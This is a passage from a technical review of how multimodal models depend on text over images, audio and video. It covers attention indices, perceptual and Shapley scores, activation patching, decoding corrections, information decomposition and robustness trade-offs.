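$$\mathrm{AEI} = \frac{A_T / (A_T + A_O)}{|T| / (|T| + |O|)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 50 text tokens and 500 image tokens, and each group gets half the attention. The average text token gets 0.01 of the attention and the average image token gets 0.001, so the MDI is 10. Text makes up 9.1% of the tokens and gets 50% of the attention, so the AEI is 5.5. Anyone who knows the token counts can calculate one index from the other, so the two are not independent evidence.

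Whether text dominates in this example depends on the measure. *OPD-V* (2026), a paper on a training method for vision-language models, instead uses the ratio of total visual attention to total text attention. That ratio is 1 here, which suggests that neither modality dominates.

### Results by modality and depth

Wu and colleagues calculated both indices for ten model-benchmark pairs, in the first two, middle two and last two layers. The table shows six of these pairs, with text's share of total attention in the last layers.

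| Model and input | Text / other tokens | MDI, early | MDI, middle | MDI, late | Text's share, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 119 / 3,584 | 2.3 | 21.1 | 33.1 | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 117 / 576 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 15.6 | 72% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15 / 2,339 | 19.1 | 140.1 | 157.5 | 49% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, sound | 71 / 80 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 51% |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 67 / 33 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 92% |
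| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 597 / 25 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 86% |

The MDI was above 1 for every kind of input except graphs. In all ten cases it was higher in the last layers than in the first, but it did not always rise steadily. In Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it reached 92 in the middle layers and then fell to 24 in the last layers.

Ranking the models by total attention to text gives a different order from ranking them by the index. VideoLLaMA3 has by far the highest index, yet its text gets slightly less than half of the attention. In GraphGPT, the apparent exception to text dominance, text gets 86% of the attention, and the index is low only because that attention is spread over about 600 text tokens.

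Wu and colleagues also sorted questions from MMMU-Pro by their MDI in LLaVA-1.5-7B and split them into five equal groups. In the group with the highest index, accuracy was 30% with the image and 10% without. In the lowest group, it was 15% with the image and 20% without. They conclude that the model uses images least on the questions where they matter most. But the result also counts against the index as a measure of reliance, because the image made the most difference to accuracy in the group with the highest index. A high index therefore cannot mean that the image had little influence. The accuracies are all multiples of five points, which suggests that the groups were small.

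Results from a conflict test also suggest that a higher MDI does not necessarily mean a stronger preference for text. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) tested 20 models on MC², a set of 2,000 conflicts between images and text. Most models preferred the text, but Qwen2.5-VL did not, although its late MDI is twice that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same paper traces modality preferences to attention patterns, so attention may still be informative when it is not reduced to a per-token average.

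### Why more tokens raise the index

To find what drives the MDI, Wu and colleagues repeated the non-text tokens five and ten times without adding content. With ten copies, the late index rose from 1.16 to 8.70 for sound, from 3.52 to 16.25 for time series and from 0.20 to 1.35 for graphs. They attribute the rise to dilution, in which redundant tokens spread attention thinly, which favours the more compact text.

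However, none of these increases was tenfold. The definition of the MDI implies

$$\frac{A_T}{A_O} = \mathrm{MDI} \times \frac{|T|}{|O|}.$$

For sound, the number of audio tokens grew tenfold and the index rose 7.5-fold, so the ratio of text attention to audio attention fell by about a quarter. The corresponding ratio also fell for time series and graphs. In all three models, the ten copies together got a larger share of the attention than the original tokens had, even though the index rose.

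He, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Curse*, make this a general objection, which they call the scaling paradox. Doubling the width and height of an image roughly quadruples its tokens, so any index that divides by the number of tokens shifts towards extreme text dominance as resolution rises. Suppose one attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) attends only to the 50 text tokens, and another only to the 500 image tokens. If the same picture takes up 5,000 tokens at a higher resolution, both heads can work exactly as before, but each image token gets on average a tenth of the attention, so the MDI rises from 10 to 100.

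They also object that averaging over a few layers hides where the bias arises. Their alternative, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD), groups inputs by token count before analysing attention, then weights layers by accuracy to emphasise those that drive correct predictions. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL with images from 112 × 112 to 896 × 896 pixels, a 64-fold increase in pixel count. DSMD did not show the false rise in text dominance, and it levelled off as extra resolution stopped helping. Grouping by token count should make comparisons within one model fairer. It is less helpful for comparing GraphGPT with VideoLLaMA3, because their inputs have almost no token counts in common.

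### Pruning redundant tokens

If redundant tokens raise the index, removing them should lower it. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens in three ways. The first removes tokens at random. The second, FastV, keeps the tokens that get the most attention in an intermediate layer of the language model. The third, FasterVLM, keeps those that get the most attention from a summary token in the image encoder.

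| Image tokens kept | Late MDI | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.63 | 33.2% |
| 10%, random | 3.49 | 30.3% |
| 10%, FastV | 3.51 | 33.4% |
| 10%, FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.7% |

All three methods lowered the index by the same amount, but random pruning also lowered accuracy by three points. A lower index therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the image better. Pruning even made text more dominant when measured by total attention, because the number of image tokens fell tenfold while the index fell only about 4.5-fold.

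In practice, most of the image tokens were unnecessary. Pruning with FasterVLM cut the time per question from 0.42 to 0.12 seconds. On MMBench-EN, where the images matter more, removing 90% of the tokens by informed selection lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 72.6%. On the video benchmark MVBench, keeping the half of the tokens with the most attention raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 61% to 64%, while keeping a random half lowered it to 58%.

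### What attention leaves out

An attention weight shows how strongly a layer draws on a token, but not what information the token carries at that layer. A word that follows an image in the prompt can absorb information from the image in an early layer, and attention to that word in later layers then counts as attention to text. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 tend to saturate in the middle layers. Low attention to them in the final layers may therefore mean that the model has already extracted the relevant information from them.

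In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention reveals which inputs are useful. They gave models simple facts such as "Bob is curious" as text, speech or diagrams, followed by written rules and a question with four options. Only one fact mattered for the answer. A linear classifier trained on the attention weights could perfectly identify the modality of each fact, but could not reliably tell the useful fact from the others.

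Changing the attention is a stronger test than observing it. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, raising the softmax temperature, which makes attention weights more even, improved reasoning when applied to the first four layers but had little effect in the middle or late layers. Early attention therefore affects the answers. The experiment does not show that reducing the imbalance between modalities caused the improvement, because a higher temperature also evens out attention among tokens of the same modality.

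### Perceptual scores

The simplest attribution method is the perceptual score, the accuracy a model loses when one modality is swapped between examples. Gat and colleagues calculated it for LXMERT, an early vision-language Transformer that answered 69.0% of the questions in VQA correctly. Swapping the images lowered accuracy to 36.5%, a perceptual score of 32.5, and swapping the questions lowered it to 27.4%, a score of 41.6.

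Gat and colleagues rescale these scores in two ways. To compare tasks, they divide by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To compare models, they divide by the model's own accuracy, which gives LXMERT 47% for the image and 60% for the question. These add up to more than 100% because the score measures how much the model needs each modality separately, so an answer that needs both counts fully towards each.

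Swapping images can expose a misleading improvement. CSS, a training method that creates extra examples by masking objects or words, had the best accuracy on VQA-CP, a version of VQA with different common answers in training and testing. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 83.1%, and it still reached 82.5% with swapped images. Gat and colleagues suspected that the extra examples had simply evened out the "yes" and "no" answers in training. They gave an older model the same mix of answers without changing any images or questions, and its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost as high as the 57.9% for CSS.

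The score also depends on how good the other inputs are. In a task of counting people in a crowd from a picture and a recording, the sound mattered more when the picture was of low quality. (The published scores are 9% and 24%, but the accuracies in the same table imply 14% for the second.)

*SHAPE* (2022) criticises the score for mixing swaps that keep the correct answer with swaps that change it. Their opposing effects can cancel out in the average, so *SHAPE* proposes a separate score for each kind of swap. Lotfinia and colleagues also kept the two kinds apart in their X-ray test.

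### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to using accuracy to measure reliance at all. If a model misreads an image and answers wrongly, removing the image leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy does not drop even though the image determined the answer. Accuracy can also miss reliance on the image in tasks that ask whether a picture and a caption match. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog will probably also reject it when the picture is missing, so accuracy does not drop, although the model may have compared the two carefully.

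MM-SHAP uses changes in the model's output instead, whether or not the output is correct. It treats the $n$ words and image patches as players in a game and gives each a Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the model sees only the tokens in $S$. The value of token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

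which is the average change in output when $j$ joins the others in random order. Text's share of the credit is then

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in O} |\phi_j|}.$$

Suppose a model takes one word and one image patch and outputs the probability that they match. The probability is 0.5 with neither, 0.6 with only the word, 0.5 with only the patch and 0.9 with both. The word adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.25. The patch adds 0 or 0.3, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.4, and the word's share, T-SHAP, is 62.5%. Removing the word from the complete input would lower the probability by 0.4, and removing the patch would lower it by 0.3, but these two losses together count the joint effect twice.

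Parcalabescu and Frank mask words with a special token and image patches by setting their pixels to zero. Real inputs have too many combinations to try them all, so they sample about twice as many combinations as there are tokens. For a typical caption and 16 patches, this means about 80 runs of the model.

Measured by T-SHAP, the models did not generally rely more on text than on images. On VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish true captions from subtly altered ones, average T-SHAP was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. The score had almost no correlation with accuracy. When a counting test switched to numbers less common in training, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69% to 43%, but its T-SHAP only fell from 47% to 46%.

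Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that LXMERT leans towards images and that Gat and colleagues were wrong to find a preference for text. The difference may come largely from the task, because the 42% figure is for matching captions, whereas Gat and colleagues tested question answering. On VQA, MM-SHAP gave text a 51.5% share. Converted to shares, the perceptual scores give text about 56%, and the accuracy losses after deleting each input give it about 61%.

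MM-SHAP is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much the inputs matter overall. One version of ALBEF rejected every caption on VALSE, true or false, and still got a T-SHAP of 62%. The score also adds up absolute values, so splitting a patch into two parts with opposite effects would increase the image's share. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by matching the number of patches to the length of the text. Anyone who reports T-SHAP should also report the total contribution and how they divided the image.

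More recent work applies the method to models that generate text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) compares how the inputs contribute to an answer with how they contribute to the model's explanation of it, to check whether the two are consistent. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) found no relationship between accuracy and the audio's share of the total contribution, and warns that MM-SHAP has limits when applied unchanged to audio models. *AMPS* (2026) calculates a contribution score for each input and uses it to predict when an attempt to shift the model's modality preference will disrupt its answers.

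### Removing only the conflicting text

*Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that followed false text had recognised the other signal, which none of these scores shows. It asks each question twice with the same recording, once with a conflicting text and once without. In one example, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, the text reads "The sound is not constant", and the question is whether the sound is constant.

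They compare the log-probabilities $s$ of two answers, $y_a$, which the audio supports, and $y_t$, which the text supports. The margin is

$$M_A = s_A(y_a) - s_A(y_t)$$

with audio alone, and

$$M_J = s_J(y_a) - s_J(y_t)$$

with audio and text together. A positive margin means that the model prefers the audio's answer. If the alarm example gets "yes" with probability 0.8 from audio alone and 0.1 with the text, then $M_A = \ln 4 \approx 1.4$ and $M_J = \ln(1/9) \approx -2.2$. The preference has flipped.

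Gao and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on three tasks from MCR-Bench and the English part of ALME, with 200 test items per task. The table gives averages over the models.

| Task | Correct, audio and false text | Correct, audio alone | Preference flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 18.2% | 85.0% | 69.3% |
| Vocal noises | 14.4% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Emotions in speech | 5.0% | 48.9% | 56.6% |
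| Spoken words (ALME) | 34.4% | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Average | 18.0% | 76.6% | 64.1% |

In 64.1% of the conflicts between audio and text, the model preferred the audio's answer when the text was absent but the text's answer when it was present. Models followed the text in 80.3% of conflicts, so most of the errors they made by following it were probably not failures to recognise the sound.

Some flips are lucky guesses, because the margin compares only two answers and a model that recognised nothing could still prefer the audio's answer about half the time. If models guess whenever they do not recognise a sound, an accuracy of 85% on yes-or-no questions means they recognised about 70% of the sounds and guessed another 15% correctly. The same calculation for ALME puts lucky guesses at only 3.5%. The ALME result is therefore the clearest evidence that models override speech they have recognised,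 and the emotion result is the weakest.

### Transplanting activations

Gao and colleagues used activation patching to find where the preference changes. They ran the model on audio alone and saved its residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They then ran it on audio and text together, replaced the vector at one position with the saved one, and checked whether the model gave the audio's answer. They used only items that showed a flip and that the model had answered correctly from audio alone.

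Patching the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, restored the audio's answer in 81% of cases on average. The rate was 98% for everyday sounds, 88% for ALME, 86% for vocal noises and 50% for emotions. Patching the positions of the audio or the question never restored it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in how the model reads out its answer, not in perception.

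The contrast between 0.81 and 0 is less informative than it looks. The audio comes before the text in the prompts, and in these models a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The audio vectors should therefore be identical in both runs, so swapping them could not change anything. At the last position of the final layer, patching copies the other run's answer almost by definition. The depth at which patching starts to change the answer is more informative. This happened in the middle to late layers, which suggests that the answer becomes fixed there.

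Control experiments in which Gao and colleagues patched in vectors from other recordings support this reading. For Qwen2-Audio on everyday sounds, the patch worked in 107 of 110 cases when the other recording had the same correct answer, and in none of 90 when it did not. So by the last position, the vector carries an answer such as "yes" more than evidence about a particular sound.

Patching at different depths traced the text's influence through the model. In the first layer, replacing the vectors of the conflicting text was enough to restore the answer the audio supported. By layer 29, replacing them had no effect, and only the last position mattered. At layer 16, patching either location had little effect, so it is still unclear how the influence moves from the text to the last position.

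Another check used linear classifiers on Qwen2-Audio's activations for vocal noises. In the late layers, they identified the correct noise about 90% of the time, with or without the false text. But a classifier trained on audio alone was right only 8.7% of the time when applied to the run with both inputs, which is worse than guessing among the six possible noises. It had probably learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which now came from the text.

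### Correcting the answer during decoding

Gao and colleagues turned this comparison into a correction method, Gated Audio Counterfactual Logit Correction (GACL). It requires no training and no access to activations. The model runs with and without the text, and GACL combines the two sets of output scores:

$$z = z_J + \alpha\,(z_A - z_J), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If both runs give the same answer, or the audio run gives no valid one, $\alpha$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise $\alpha$ grows with the gap between the best and second-best answers in the audio run, so an uncertain audio answer has little effect. The preference between the two answers flips back when

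$$\alpha > \frac{|M_J|}{M_A + |M_J|}.$$

In the alarm example, this threshold is about 0.61. GACL would not correct that error at its recommended general setting, where $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.5. At that setting, it corrects a conflict only if the preference for the audio's answer without the text is stronger than the preference for the text's answer when the text is included.

With settings tuned for each model and task, accuracy on conflicts rose by an average of 52.6 points on the three tasks other than the emotion task. Accuracy with true text fell by an average of 4.4 points over all four tasks. GACL outperformed two earlier methods in 39 of 40 comparisons. Those methods compare the model's normal output with its output when the audio is missing or distorted. Fine-tuning on the MCR-Bench tasks gave higher accuracy on conflicts than GACL (65.3% against 54.0%) but lowered accuracy with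 true text by 11.0 points.

The method also worked for images without further tuning. On conflicts from MC², it raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 43.0% to 83.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 55.5% to 82.0%. It lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point when the text was true.

GACL cannot recover a signal that the model did not recognise. On emotions, where audio alone gave the right answer less than half the time, it gained only 8.9 points. It also nearly doubled the running time in one test, from 0.15 to 0.28 seconds per item. More fundamentally, it can only move answers towards the audio, which was always right in these conflicts. If a user already knows that the text is false, leaving out the text is simpler.

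### Not perceived or overruled

The paired questions are useful even without the correction. A tester only has to compare the model's two answers to each item, so the method also works for commercial models whose activations are not accessible.

| Signal alone | Signal with false text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No failure on this item |
| Right | Follows the text | The model recognised the signal and overruled it |
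| Wrong | Follows the text | The model did not recognise the signal |
| Wrong | Right | A guess, or the model rejected the text without using the signal |

Qwen2-Audio answered 96.0% of the ALME questions correctly from audio alone, but only 37.5% when false text was added. A better audio encoder would hardly help, but changing how the model settles conflicts could. On emotions, it scored 46.5% from audio alone and 0% with false text. Even if it settled every conflict in favour of the audio, more than half of those answers would still be wrong, so it first has to get better at recognising emotions. Poor recognition and poor handling of conflicts can also be linked. *Beyond Fixed Biases* found that models follow a modality less often when they are less certain about it relative to the other.

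A single pair of answers can mislead, especially when there are only two options. Repeating each question with the options in a different order helps identify guesses. If the model's probabilities are available, the differences between the options' probabilities also show how strong each preference was.

A model can also fail to use a signal it has recognised, even when nothing contradicts that signal. In Wang and colleagues' puzzles, four models averaged 94.5% accuracy when the text contained all the relevant facts and the speech and diagrams contained irrelevant ones, but 70.3% when the relevant facts were spread across all three. Three of the models could identify the facts almost perfectly when that was their only task. Prompting them to list the facts before reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy. When a model fails without any conflicting text, a tester can therefore check whether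 it recognised the signal by asking it to report what the image or audio contains.

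## Deciding whether the dependence is a fault

A test can show that a model depends on text, but deciding whether it should depend on text less also requires knowing what the other modalities could have contributed and how often the text is missing or wrong in deployment.

### The case for relying on text

Suppose one network estimates a speaker's sentiment from the words and another from the voice. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for the words and 3 for the voice. Weighting the two estimates equally gives an error variance of $(1 + 3)/4 = 1$, no better than the words alone. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the words get 3/4 and the voice gets 1/4, which lowers the error variance to 0.75.

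*Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) applies this argument to the training of multimodal networks. It concludes that a network should rely on each modality in inverse proportion to its variance, rather than equally. On the AVE dataset, the best ratio of reliance between the two modalities was 3 to 1. A training method based on this rule improved results on five datasets.

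The argument assumes that the variances stay the same after training. If a failing speech recogniser raises the variance of the text estimate from 1 to 9, the old weights give a combined variance of 5.25, although the voice alone would give 3. The best weights are now 1/4 for the text and 3/4 for the voice, which give a variance of 2.25. So it is sound for a model to rely mostly on intact text, but it is a fault to keep doing so when the text is visibly damaged and the voice contains enough information to be worth switching to.

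### What the other channels can replace

The partial information decomposition introduced earlier, with its redundant ($R$), unique ($U_T$, $U_V$) and synergistic ($S$) parts, makes this condition precise. Each modality alone provides

$$I(Y; T) = R + U_T, \qquad I(Y; V) = R + U_V .$$

Losing the text removes $U_T + S$, which no training method can recover. Of the information the text supplied, only $R$ is still available from the other modalities.

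When a speaker says "I would give it two stars" in a neutral voice with a blank face, the information about their opinion is unique to the text, so removing the text loses it. Removing the text can also lose this information when speakers are sarcastic. Suppose the words either praise or criticise, the tone is either sincere or ironic, and irony reverses the meaning. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the words nor the tone alone reveals anything about the speaker's opinion, but together they determine it, so the whole bit of information is synergistic. A model that can only guess without the words is then doing as well as any model could.

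Measuring the four parts is harder than defining them. The two equations above and the one for the total make three equations for four unknowns. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) explains that a definition of redundancy has to supply the missing condition, and that the values depend on which definition one picks. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, consider all distributions $q$ that preserve how each modality relates to the answer but may pair the modalities differently. They define synergy as

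$$S = I_p(Y; T, V) - \min_q I_q(Y; T, V),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution. Synergy is thus the information that disappears under the least informative pairing. In the sarcasm example, some pairing of words and tones makes the answer completely unpredictable, so $S$ is the full bit.

### Estimates for real datasets

Liang and colleagues estimated the four parts for several datasets. They also asked three people to rate each part on 50 examples per dataset, and rescaled the ratings to match the estimated total. The table shows their results in bits for CMU-MOSEI and MUStARD, a dataset of sarcasm in television series. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the information that remains without text.

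| Dataset | Redundant | Unique to text | Unique to other modality | Synergistic | Left without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, estimated | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 35% |
| CMU-MOSEI, human ratings | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 57% |
| MUStARD, estimated | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 33% |
| MUStARD, human ratings | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 34% |

The estimates for CMU-MOSEI support the view that relying mainly on text is justified, because text alone provides 0.75 of the 0.82 bits. The human raters thought that more information would remain without text. They watched the videos, while the estimator used features extracted from them, so information lost during extraction may explain part of the difference.

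The estimator is also imprecise. On artificial data with 0.56 bits of purely synergistic information, it estimated 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 bits of redundancy. Such an error makes lost text look easier to replace than it is.

Later estimates disagree sharply. Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, found that 65% of the information in the text and video of CMU-MOSEI was synergistic, compared with about 5% in the earlier estimate. But their values describe the representations their network learned, which can be misleading about new clips. For sound and picture on CMU-MOSI, the four parts of their decomposition add up to 9.65, which under their assumptions would allow almost perfect predictions, yet the network's predictions had a correlation of only 0.149 with the true sentiment. The decomposition is useful for reasoning about what a model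 could recover, but its published values are too unreliable to settle whether a particular model is at fault.

The same method can describe what a model uses if it is applied to the model's predictions instead of the correct answers. Liang and colleagues found that the more unique information a model took from a modality, the more its performance dropped without that modality ($\rho = 0.8$). When there was little unique information, the drop correlated with synergy ($\rho = 0.73$) but not with redundancy ($\rho = 0.01$). A large drop can therefore mean that the model has learned to combine its inputs.

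Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, saw this in 26 models. On MMBench and POPE, the models whose answers showed more synergy were more accurate ($\rho \approx 0.75$) and lost more accuracy without the image ($\rho = 0.81$ and $0.74$). On PMC-VQA, a set of medical-image questions, accuracy also rose with the information that models took from language alone ($\rho = 0.41$), so relying on knowledge from text can be an advantage. These are correlations, and Xiu and colleagues simulated a missing modality by replacing its embeddings with noise.

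### How well voice and face do on their own

A more practical way to estimate how much accuracy a sentiment model could have kept without text is to check how models trained to handle missing inputs score on sound and picture alone. *QA-MoE* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own model with five others. The table gives each model's accuracy at telling positive clips from negative ones, and adds the model from *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction*.

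| Model | MOSI, text | MOSI, audio and video | MOSEI, text | MOSEI, audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTN | 79.1% | 57.5% | 82.6% | 63.7% |
| MMIN | 83.8% | 60.4% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| IMDer | 84.8% | 63.6% | 84.5% | 64.9% |
| MoMKE | 86.6% | 64.0% | 86.5% | 73.3% |
| PaSE | 84.7% | 63.4% | 84.4% | 72.0% |
| QA-MoE | 87.2% | 65.7% | 87.6% | 73.2% |
| Iterative proxy correction | 84.9% | 59.3% | 85.8% | 65.4% |

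For comparison, the constant answer described earlier gets 57.8% on CMU-MOSI. For CMU-MOSEI, *Mixture of Disentangled Experts with Missing Modalities for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists 1,350 negative, 1,025 neutral and 2,284 positive test clips. A constant answer therefore gets 62.9% if the neutral clips are excluded and 71.0% if they count as "not negative".

On CMU-MOSI, the best model gained about 8 points from voice and face, and the weakest gained nothing. On CMU-MOSEI, the best gain was 10 points under the first scoring method and 2 under the second. QA-MoE's F1 on CMU-MOSEI was 73.2, still well above the 59 or less that a constant answer would get, so its answers did depend on the clip. Voice and face also carry overlapping information. On CMU-MOSI, QA-MoE scored 63.7% from voice alone, 62.6% from face alone, and only 65.7% from both.

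QA-MoE is designed for damaged inputs, but its accuracy on CMU-MOSI fell from 90.0% to 65.7% without the text. The model therefore depends on text on this dataset, although Zhu and colleagues say their results prove that it does not rely on a single modality. It presumably does so because the words contain most of the evidence.

MISA scored 82.4 with intact inputs and roughly 44 to 56 on clips without text. If 65.7 is about the best score that voice and face allow, then about 17 points of MISA's loss were unavoidable and another 10 to 22 were avoidable. This split is rough, because the models use different features and the MISA figures are F1 scores, but it suggests that only part of the drop is the model's fault.

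The limit applies to current features and training sets, and faces and voices may contain more information than these capture. Progress has become slow, though. *MSRGF* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 1.3% on CMU-MOSEI over earlier methods when whole modalities are missing. Training only on audio and video does not necessarily help either. The five networks that Ma and Yu trained this way scored between 44.5% and 52.7% on CMU-MOSI.

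Human judgments can provide an independent estimate of how much information each modality carries. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), some annotators judged a clip from the muted video, others from the words, and others from both. If people can judge the sentiment from the muted video and the model cannot, the video contains information that the model or its features fail to capture.

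### What video adds to intact text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the other modalities help when nothing is wrong with the text. They used MMLA, a benchmark of about 61,000 utterances from nine datasets, including CMU-MOSI. Its tasks include sentiment, emotion, sarcasm, humour and the speaker's intent. Multimodal models received the transcript and the video without sound, while text-only language models received just the transcript.

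Without fine-tuning, video gave no clear advantage. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, 52.6%, but InternLM2.5-7B, a small text-only model, reached 50.3% and beat every multimodal model of similar size. The fairest comparison is between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which is built on a Qwen2 language model of the same size. The text-only model scored 48.5% and the multimodal one 47.1%.

Fine-tuning on each task reversed the order, with Qwen2-7B scoring 66.2% and Qwen2-VL-7B scoring 67.6%. The best multimodal model, Qwen2-VL-72B, reached 69.2%, compared with 66.2% for the best text-only model, but it had about nine times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement over text-only models substantial, but between the matched 7B models it was only about 1.5 points.

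A gain this small could mean that the words already contain most of the evidence, or that the models are poor at reading faces. MMLA's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't cover tone of voice. They also don't show how useful video would be as a backup, because adding video to intact text can contribute only $U_V + S$, whereas a model without text has to rely on $R + U_V$. If a speaker's face always gave the same evidence as the words, video would add nothing to accuracy on MMLA, yet it could replace the transcript completely.

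### When a more robust model is worth its cost

Even if a loss is avoidable, avoiding it may lower accuracy on intact inputs. Suppose a company that analyses customer calls on video is choosing between two models. Model A is right on 84% of calls with a transcript and 45% without. Model B is right on 83% and 58%. If the transcript is missing in a share $p$ of calls, their overall accuracies in percent are

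$$84 - 39p \quad \text{and} \quad 83 - 25p .$$

These are equal at $p = 1/14$, or about 7%. If 2% of transcripts are missing, A leads 83.2% to 82.5%. If 20% are missing, B leads 78.0% to 76.2%.

Small errors in the measured accuracies can move the break-even point a lot. On 686 clips, the size of the CMU-MOSI test set, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the 1-point difference between the models on intact calls. If the true difference were 3 points and the scores for missing transcripts were unchanged, B would be better only when more than 19% of transcripts were missing. If there were no difference, B would be better whenever any transcripts were missing.

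Costs move the point too. Let a mistake on a call without a transcript cost $k$ times as much as one on an intact call, perhaps because nobody can check it against the words later. The models then break even when

$$\frac{p}{1 - p} = \frac{1}{13k},$$

since B makes one more mistake per 100 intact calls and 13 fewer per 100 calls without a transcript. With $k = 5$, B is the better choice as soon as 1.5% of transcripts are missing.

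Published summaries of robustness usually don't weight failures by how often they occur. Lin and colleagues summarise each model by its competence, which is its average performance across a range of missing-data conditions, and its resilience, which is the standard deviation across them. The average counts rare and common conditions equally, and a model that performs equally badly in every condition has a standard deviation of zero. A company that records how often each failure occurs can calculate a more useful average by weighting the conditions accordingly.

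If the damage is easy to detect, the company can use more than one model. A program can check for empty transcripts, send calls with text to A, and send the rest to B or to a model trained only on sound and picture. This routing is at least as accurate as either model alone at any value of $p$. It does not work for transcripts that are well-formed but false, which the company would have to test separately.

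### A decision procedure

1. **Name the likely damage.** Zhuang and colleagues mention incomplete transcripts, unavailable speech segments and faces lost through occlusion or tracking failures. For each channel, decide whether it is likely to be missing, garbled or false, since these need different tests.
2. **Measure the loss.** Damage test inputs in the same way and score them separately from intact ones. Report the score of a constant answer as well.
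3. **Compare it with the unimodal baseline.** If the model does as well as one trained only on the remaining channels, the loss probably comes from the task. If it does worse, the difference is a loss that better training could avoid. For false text, also compare the score with what the model achieves when the text is removed.
4. **Weigh the avoidable loss by frequency and cost.** Include any accuracy that the more robust model gives up on intact inputs, and check whether the conclusion survives the uncertainty in the scores.
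5. **Check whether the model signals the damage.** A model that reports a missing input lets the user supply it again or ask a person. If it instead describes a picture it never received, as many multimodal language models do, that is a fault even when no model could have answered correctly.

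## Reducing the dependence and testing again

A loss in performance that better training could avoid may have several causes, and a fix for one may not help with another. Rebalancing a classifier's training helps if its audio encoder learned little, but it may not help a language model that recognises a sound and then follows a false caption, because that model's encoder is already good enough.

| What the tests found | Repairs to try |
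|---|---|
| The joint model does worse on the remaining modality than a model trained on that modality alone | Slow down the stronger encoder, give each encoder its own loss, or hide the stronger modality in some training examples |
| The model copes with intact inputs but fails on garbled or partly missing ones | Train on damaged inputs, reconstruct what is missing, or weight each input by its quality |
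| A multimodal language model answers correctly from the image or sound alone but follows text that contradicts it | Steer the hidden states, train on preferences, or contrast two runs during decoding |

### Slowing down the stronger encoder

On-the-fly gradient modulation with generalisation enhancement (OGM-GE) is the method that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2022 along with their analysis of the shared error signal. At every training step, it estimates how well each modality would do alone, using only that modality's part of the final layer. In the notation used earlier, with text in place of images, the estimate for clip $i$ is the probability of the correct class $y_i$:

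$$s_i^t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_t\,\varphi_t + \tfrac{b}{2}\right)_{y_i}, \qquad s_i^a = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_a\,\varphi_a + \tfrac{b}{2}\right)_{y_i}.$$

The ratio of their sums over the batch, $\rho_t = \sum_i s_i^t / \sum_i s_i^a$, shows how far the text is ahead, and $\rho_a = 1/\rho_t$. OGM-GE then multiplies the gradient $g_m$ of each encoder by

$$k_m = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha \rho_m) & \text{if } \rho_m > 1, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

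and updates the encoder's weights by

$$\theta_m \leftarrow \theta_m - \eta\,(k_m g_m + h_m).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the method, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $h_m$ is random noise that varies as much as the gradient normally does from batch to batch.

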